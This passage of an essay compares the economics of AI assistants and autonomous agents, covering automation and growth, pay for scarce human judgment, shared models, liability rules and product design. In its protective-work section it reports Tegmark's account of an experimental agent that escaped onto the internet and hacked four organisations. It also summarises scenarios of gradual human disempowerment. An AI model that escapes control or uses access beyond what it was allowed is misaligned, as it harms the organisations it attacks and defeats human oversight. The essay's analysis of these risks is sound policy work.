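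The history of automation suggests that reserving tasks for people can greatly slow productivity growth. Jones and Tonetti estimate that if American businesses had stopped handing new tasks to machines in 1950, they would have lost at least 87% of their productivity growth up to 2023, even with machines still improving at the tasks they already did.

The exact figure is uncertain. It falls to 57% if the elasticity is 0.1, and it relies on ChatGPT's estimates of when each task became automatic. Markus' Academy's *Past Automation and Future AI* (2026), a summary of a talk the two economists gave a month before this draft, attributes only around half of past growth to automation. The comparison also doesn't quite separate autonomy from assistance, because an assistant takes over tasks too, such as drafting. But an economy limited to assistance would have to stop automating at some point, and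 the tasks it kept for people would hold back the rest.

An economy that stopped short of full automation might give up little for a long time. In the first of Jones and Tonetti's two scenarios, AI continues the past pattern of automation across American business. Growth rises slowly, reaching only 2.5% a year by 2075. For the next 75 years, it makes almost no difference whether people keep 3% of tasks forever or machines eventually do them all.

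In the other scenario, machines throughout the economy improve as fast as they have in the computer industry. Economic growth approaches 10% a year by 2040, and income becomes infinite before 2060 unless some essential tasks always need people. Infinite income should not be taken literally, but on this path, keeping tasks for people would noticeably reduce income within a few decades.

Even the fast scenario may be too slow. Bayesian Investor's blog post *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026) forecasts growth of at least 30% a year by 2040, because its author expects automation sooner than Jones and Tonetti assume. Much of their evidence comes from machines that could do only narrow tasks. An AI that can learn almost any office job might remove many bottlenecks at about the same time, so past rates of automation could be a poor guide to future ones.

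Physical work could hold back both kinds of economy, just as it limits both uses of AI in a single project. *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) examines what happens if some essential physical tasks are very hard to automate. If computing is limited, people may keep those tasks because automating them would take too much of it, but if it is unlimited, they keep only those that no amount could automate. Jones and Tonetti's examples of work that may need people for decades include rewiring an old building and helping a patient with dementia through a confused night.

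### Why scarce human work can pay well while growth slows

In *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, Jones (2026) points out that a desktop computer now has 100 million times as many transistors as people had in the 1970s, but its user is not 100 million times as productive. Someone still has to decide what to calculate, and that decision can become very valuable when calculations are almost free.

Suppose a client pays for legal advice that needs both a lawyer's judgment and an AI's research. The advice is worth $100 an hour at first, and the lawyer and the AI each contribute half of that value. The elasticity of substitution between them is 0.5, and each is paid its marginal product. As models improve, the AI does more research while the lawyer still works one hour.

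| Research by AI in the hour | Value of the advice | Lawyer's pay | Payment for AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 unit | $100 | $50 | $50 |
| 2 units | $133 | $89 | $44 |
| 4 units | $160 | $128 | $32 |
| 8 units | $178 | $158 | $20 |
| 16 units | $188 | $177 | $11 |
| unlimited | $200 | $200 | $0 |

From the first row to the fifth, the lawyer's pay more than triples, while the value of the advice less than doubles. Successive doublings of research add 33%, 20%, 11% and 6% to that value. The lawyer's judgment is now the scarce part, so the client would pay a lot for slightly more of it and almost nothing for more research. Rising pay for lawyers could therefore mean that a shortage of their time was holding assisted work back, and it wouldn't be evidence that assisted work was keeping up with autonomous work.

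In Jones and Tonetti's model, if people always keep some essential tasks, workers' share of national income eventually approaches 100%, while growth falls to about 0.5% a year, the assumed rate at which people improve. If machines take over every task, growth explodes and the owners of capital receive nearly all the income.

Workers can earn a good income from a tiny share of a huge economy. Catalini and colleagues describe a model by Restrepo in which AI eventually does all the work that growth depends on. Wages settle at the cost of the computing needed to do the same work. Workers as a group earn at least as much as they did before AI, even as their share of GDP approaches zero. Whether people would be better off in Agent World than in Tool World therefore depends partly on who owns the computers, which GDP doesn't measure.

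Human judgment also stays highly paid only while few people can supply it. If lawyers who used to draft contracts retrain to review them, or if a better assistant lets beginners judge a contract as well as a partner, output rises but the partner's pay may fall. In the example based on Ide and Talamàs's model, the strong advice-only AI more than doubles the pay of the least knowledgeable people and cuts the pay of the most knowledgeable by about a fifth.

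## Can favouring assistance work if both uses share the same models?

Some people want AI to keep assisting workers because they expect workers to earn more that way, and others because they think autonomous AI is dangerous. Either group might try to build better assistants, but that may not be enough if autonomous agents run on the same models.

### What follows from sharing a model

The inference has two steps:

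1. When assistants and agents share a model, work that improves the model for assistants also improves the agents.
2. The agents gain more from that work, so the balance shifts towards autonomy.

Step 1 requires only that both uses share a model, so it would hold even if agents gained a tenth as much as assistants. Someone who fears what powerful agents might do can therefore worry about a better shared model without believing that the gains are unequal. There is less reason to worry if the only goal is for assistance to stay ahead, unless step 2 is also true, and step 2 is false wherever assistants gain at least as much as agents.

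Even if both steps hold, a company can still make improvements that help only assistants, such as a clearer screen for reading drafts. At the invented firm, assisted work gained 20% from each new model while autonomous work doubled. The third upgrade added $112 a day more to autonomous work than to assisted work. At the same rates, the fourth would add $454 a day more and the fifth $1,185. To keep autonomous work from catching up, the firm would have to improve its assistant by roughly those amounts. It didn't need any such improvements for the first two upgrades, but it would soon need larger ones than a clearer screen could provide.

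### Do assistants and agents have to share a model?

The inference doesn't apply to a tool with its own model. Max Tegmark, a physicist at MIT, wants society to rely on controllable tools, many of them specialised. Web Summit's *The 95% AI*, a summary of one of his talks, lists three "superpowers" an AI system can have: intelligence in some domain, generality and autonomy. Tegmark counts a system as a controllable tool if it has only one or two. His examples are AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, and self-driving cars.

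Tegmark's tools are not all human-paced assistants, since a self-driving car doesn't wait for a person's decisions. He objects to combining all three powers, so a world that followed his advice could still contain a great deal of autonomous AI.

Anthony Aguirre, chief executive of the Future of Life Institute, which Tegmark co-founded, holds a similar view. The institute's *Why We Should Build AI Tools, Not AI Replacements* discusses his essay series *A Better Path for AI*, in which he argues for purpose-built tools under meaningful human control. A better AlphaFold would not help an agent review contracts, but it could help one design drugs, because the agent could run AlphaFold thousands of times a day without a biologist. Using separate models therefore stops improvements to tools from also helping agents only if agents can't use the tools.

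The computer scientist Boaz Barak thinks tools and agents specialise more than they compete. He accepts that people will build useful agents, and doesn't claim that tools alone would bring the same economic benefits. He argues, against Gwern's essay, that most of a model's intelligence comes from learning to predict a huge, fixed body of data. Developers could not give a model trillions of lessons if it had to act and wait for a reward each time. Barak says developers can turn the same trained predictor into a chatbot or an agent by adding a small adapter. He estimated that training the predictor took 99.9% of the computing for models like GPT-3.5, though that share has probably fallen as developers have done more training by trial and error.

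Barak's picture is a reason to doubt that agents must be more intelligent than tools, but it supports step 1. If nearly all the ability is in the forklift, improving it improves both uses. Developers may also be unable to keep a strong model tool-like. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, an online supplement to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that models behave more like agents as developers train them to be more effective.

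### Can a society resist the pressure towards autonomy?

The founders of Mechanize, a company that wants to speed up the automation of work, think favouring assistance cannot work. In *The future of AI is already written*, Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) call the choice between tools and agents a false one. They argue that a person with a vacuum cleaner still has to be in each room, whereas a thousand robots could clean a thousand rooms at once. They expect AI to assist people only while its abilities are limited, then to replace them in nearly every job. They welcome this because they expect it to bring medical cures and great wealth.

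Much of the evidence comes from the history of inventions. For example, lawyers for Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed papers for almost identical telephones on the same day in 1876. Such cases suggest that stopping one inventor rarely stops an invention, but a society might still limit how people use it.

Barnett and colleagues argue that countries could restrict nuclear power because coal and gas do much the same job, but many built nuclear weapons because nothing could replace them. By this reasoning, a country's ability to restrict agents depends on how well assistants can replace them. If agents gain only slightly more from each new model, the country could stick to assistance without losing much. If the gap grows as large as in RAND's simulations, where Tool World typically gave up about 40% of its possible output by 2045, it would be much more tempted to abandon the policy.

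Jan Kulveit and his colleagues also expect strong pressure towards autonomy, but they fear the result. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) describes how people could lose control without any AI system attacking them. They could stay rich, through shares or government payments, while AI systems made more and more of the economy's decisions. GDP might keep rising even as most activity went into building computers and running calculations that did nothing for people.

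*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises such scenarios for assuming that AI will progress without interruption. The inference from shared models has a similar weakness. If models stopped improving, the unequal gains from upgrades would end, although firms could still hand more work to the agents they already had.

### Is assistance good enough for protective work?

People who favour assistance may only need it to be good enough for certain jobs that make everyone safer, even if it doesn't keep up with agents. In Keep The Future Human's *Engineering the future*, Aguirre proposes a national programme in which AI tools help rewrite existing software so that a computer can prove it is secure. He also wants ways to prove that an AI system has a working off-switch. He admits that relying on tools would delay some medical cures, but thinks tools could still provide almost everything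 people want from AI.

This reply can succeed even if agents gain far more from each upgrade, because it depends on whether assistants can reach a fixed standard. For example, if a program is provably free of one kind of flaw, an attacker can't exploit that flaw, however good its agents are. Only the ceiling reading would rule out assistants reaching such a standard through better models.

In his talk *Provably Safe AI*, Tegmark explains how such software might work. A person specifies exactly what a program should do, AI writes the program and a proof that it meets the specification, and a checker only 300 lines long verifies the proof. Tegmark reported that AI managed this for 82% of specifications in Dafny, a programming language designed for such proofs, and 27% in Lean. These rates are probably out of date, since Claude agents have proved Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean.

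However, someone still has to know what to specify. For example, a proof that a messaging app encrypts every message won't protect a user who gives a stranger their password.

Tegmark's method also relies on AI working autonomously, because the person may never read the program or the proof. He wants powerful AI to write the software without being part of the finished product, as an engineer might write the software that steers a rocket without steering it himself. Improving the agents that write the software would then be part of the protective work.

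When defenders have to keep up with attackers, whether assistance is good enough depends on what agents can do. Suppose a hospital's programmers can repair 10 flaws a day with an AI assistant, while attackers' agents find 5. With a new model, the programmers can repair 12 a day, but the agents find 20. The programmers have gained, but the hospital is less safe. Its programmers could use agents too, though that would mean giving up on assistance for this work.

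Agents can already carry out such attacks. In Democracy Now!'s *Less Regulated Than Sandwiches*, Tegmark describes an experimental OpenAI agent that worked on a task for four and a half days, escaped onto the internet and hacked into four other organisations. He says people should stop thinking of advanced AI as passive chatbots. He wants safety standards that companies must meet before they release a system, and a ban on AI that improves itself without people. Neither measure depends on assistants becoming better than agents.

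### Can better design save people time?

A well-designed product can help people decide faster without taking decisions away from them. *A Better Way to Think About AI* (2025), by MIT economist David Autor and Google executive James Manyika, gives the example of the head-up display in an aircraft. The display combines readings from many instruments into one picture in front of the pilot, who still flies the plane. According to Autor and Manyika, planes suffer fewer tail strikes and burst tyres when pilots land with these displays than when automatic systems land them.

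A good model can fail to help people if the tool built on it is poorly designed. Autor and Manyika describe a study in which an AI tool for reading chest scans was more accurate than two thirds of radiologists, yet did not make radiologists more accurate on average. The tool gave them a prediction but no way to discuss it, so they could only accept or overrule it. A redesign that fixed this would help assisted radiologists even if the model stayed the same.

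But better design can save only so much time, and any further speedup requires people to make fewer decisions. At 20 contracts a day, the lawyer needs ten days to read 200, or five if a better screen halves her reading time. To finish in one day, the firm would have to send out 160 contracts without her approval, because she could read only 40. The product would then be handling those 160 as an autonomous system, even if the firm still called it an assistant.

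Some decisions must be made too quickly to consult a person. *Agency in Humans and AI* (2026), a working paper from the University of Michigan, points out that a driverless car may have only a split second to avoid an accident.

Asking people to handle only the difficult cases saves time, but it can leave them unprepared. In 2009, ice blocked the airspeed sensors on Air France Flight 447, and the autopilot returned control to the crew. The pilots had little recent practice in flying by hand, and at least 19 warnings added to their confusion. They stalled the plane and it crashed, though they could have recovered. Autor and Manyika blame a design that used the pilots' skills only in an emergency. The lawyer could face a milder version of this if software handled every routine contract and sent her only the unusual ones.

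Better design can also help agents that stop for approval. The lawyer in the earlier example could supervise seven agents instead of four if a better screen cut each check from 20 minutes to 10. So a firm that invests in easier checking may end up using more agents, even if it meant to favour assistance.

### Can rules make unchecked work less valuable?

A law can make firms pay more for the errors of unattended AI, so the AI has to succeed more often before using it is profitable. In the earlier contract example, a correct clause was worth $50, an error cost $450 and each run cost $2. Suppose a new law raises the cost of an error to $4,500 if nobody has read the clause. The program now has to succeed 98.9% of the time to break even, up from 90.4%. The table again assumes that the lawyer catches every bad clause she reads.

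| Success rate | Assisted work, 20 drafts a day | Unattended work, 180 a night, old law | Unattended work, 180 a night, new law |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | $500 | $0 | $0 |
| 95% | $650 | $4,140 | $0 |
| 99% | $690 | $7,740 | $450 |
| 99.9% | $699 | $8,550 | $7,821 |

Under the new law, the upgrade from 80% to 95% helps only the lawyer. But the upgrade from 99% to 99.9% makes the unattended work worth $7,371 more a night, compared with $810 more under the old law. Liability therefore discourages the use of unreliable agents and gives developers a stronger reason to make reliable ones. It may make autonomy safer without keeping assistance ahead for long.

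A rule that a person must sign off every result would be harder to weaken by improving the model, because unsigned work would have no legal value, however accurate. The lawyer's speed would then limit the overnight program too. But she could sign all 180 contracts in half an hour by spending ten seconds on each. To have much effect, the rule would have to make her responsible for what she signed or set a minimum standard for checking.

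Car makers may already be responding to liability. Kessler (2026), in *The Real AI Fear*, reports that BMW and Mercedes had approval in Germany for cars that let drivers look away from the road. In 2026, both paused the technology and went back to systems that the driver must watch. Both cited costs, but Kessler suspects, without offering direct evidence, that the real reason was liability: a court would probably blame the driver for a crash in a supervised car and the manufacturer for one in an eyes-off car. Waymo runs driverless taxis, however, so liability doesn't stop every company.

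Some proposals would use liability to favour tools. Aguirre would impose the strictest liability on systems that are highly capable, general and autonomous, and ordinary rules on systems that lack one of these properties. According to the announcement reposted by Donline (2026), *A Better Path* includes a framework that would give companies a market incentive to sell controllable tools instead of agents. A proposal from interface, a think tank, sets out five levels of autonomy for agents. Users would bear most of the liability at the lowest levels, and developers would bear more at the highest.

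Deciding who caused the harm can be difficult. Yao (2026) notes in *Acting with AI* that an agent may cause harm in a way that its user didn't choose and its developer didn't foresee. He would keep the ordinary law on defective products when a person uses AI purely as a tool, and would distinguish cases where the person and the AI plan together from those where the AI departs from the person's intentions on its own.

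Companies can be held liable for assistants too. *AI and Liability* (Schneier, June 2026) reported that a German court had held Google liable for its AI search summaries, rejecting the defence that users could check the summaries themselves. If other courts agree, companies won't be able to avoid liability just by leaving the final decision to a person. That might encourage them to make assistants more accurate, but it would also remove part of the advantage that Aguirre wants tools to have.

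Governments may not pass such laws or enforce them. According to AIhub, the European Union has withdrawn its planned AI Liability Directive, and a proposal to amend its AI Act has delayed meaningful enforcement until 2027 or 2028. Barnett and colleagues would expect any country with strict rules to fall behind its rivals. The rules could still work where customers have to buy locally, as with licensed medical care, but they would be weaker for software that firms can buy from abroad.

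### Do assisted people benefit first?

People with assistants can benefit from a better model before agents become reliable enough to work alone. Autor and Manyika explain this by comparing a stethoscope with an elevator. A stethoscope that doesn't always reveal the problem still helps, because the doctor also uses their own judgment, but an elevator that regularly stopped between floors would be of little use.

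Their example of premature automation is a factory General Motors opened in Michigan in 1984. The company hoped to run it with very few people, but the robots fitted Buick bumpers to Cadillacs and sprayed paint on one another. The factory closed in 1992. Better robots could have kept making expensive mistakes for years, while smaller improvements to the workers' tools would have helped immediately.

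But people don't automatically gain during this period. Autor and Manyika warn that beginners may trust false answers because they can't spot the errors, and that checking every suggestion can take as much time as the AI saves.

Barnett and colleagues agree that AI will mostly assist people at first, so they differ from Autor and Manyika mainly over how long this phase will last and whether to shorten it. In August 2025, Autor and Manyika wrote that AI probably wouldn't be ready to take over expert jobs for most of the next decade. They did not expect people to keep every task forever, and thought AI might eventually take over driving entirely.

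Their estimate now seems too long for some technical work. METR's 50% time horizon has grown from about two hours to a working week since they wrote. But many jobs need a much higher success rate, and even the strongest models fell short in Hong's tests of real work. The period in which assistance gains more will probably end at different times for different tasks. It may already be over for proofs that a computer can check, but for many years clients deciding whether to buy a company may want a lawyer to read the AI's advice.
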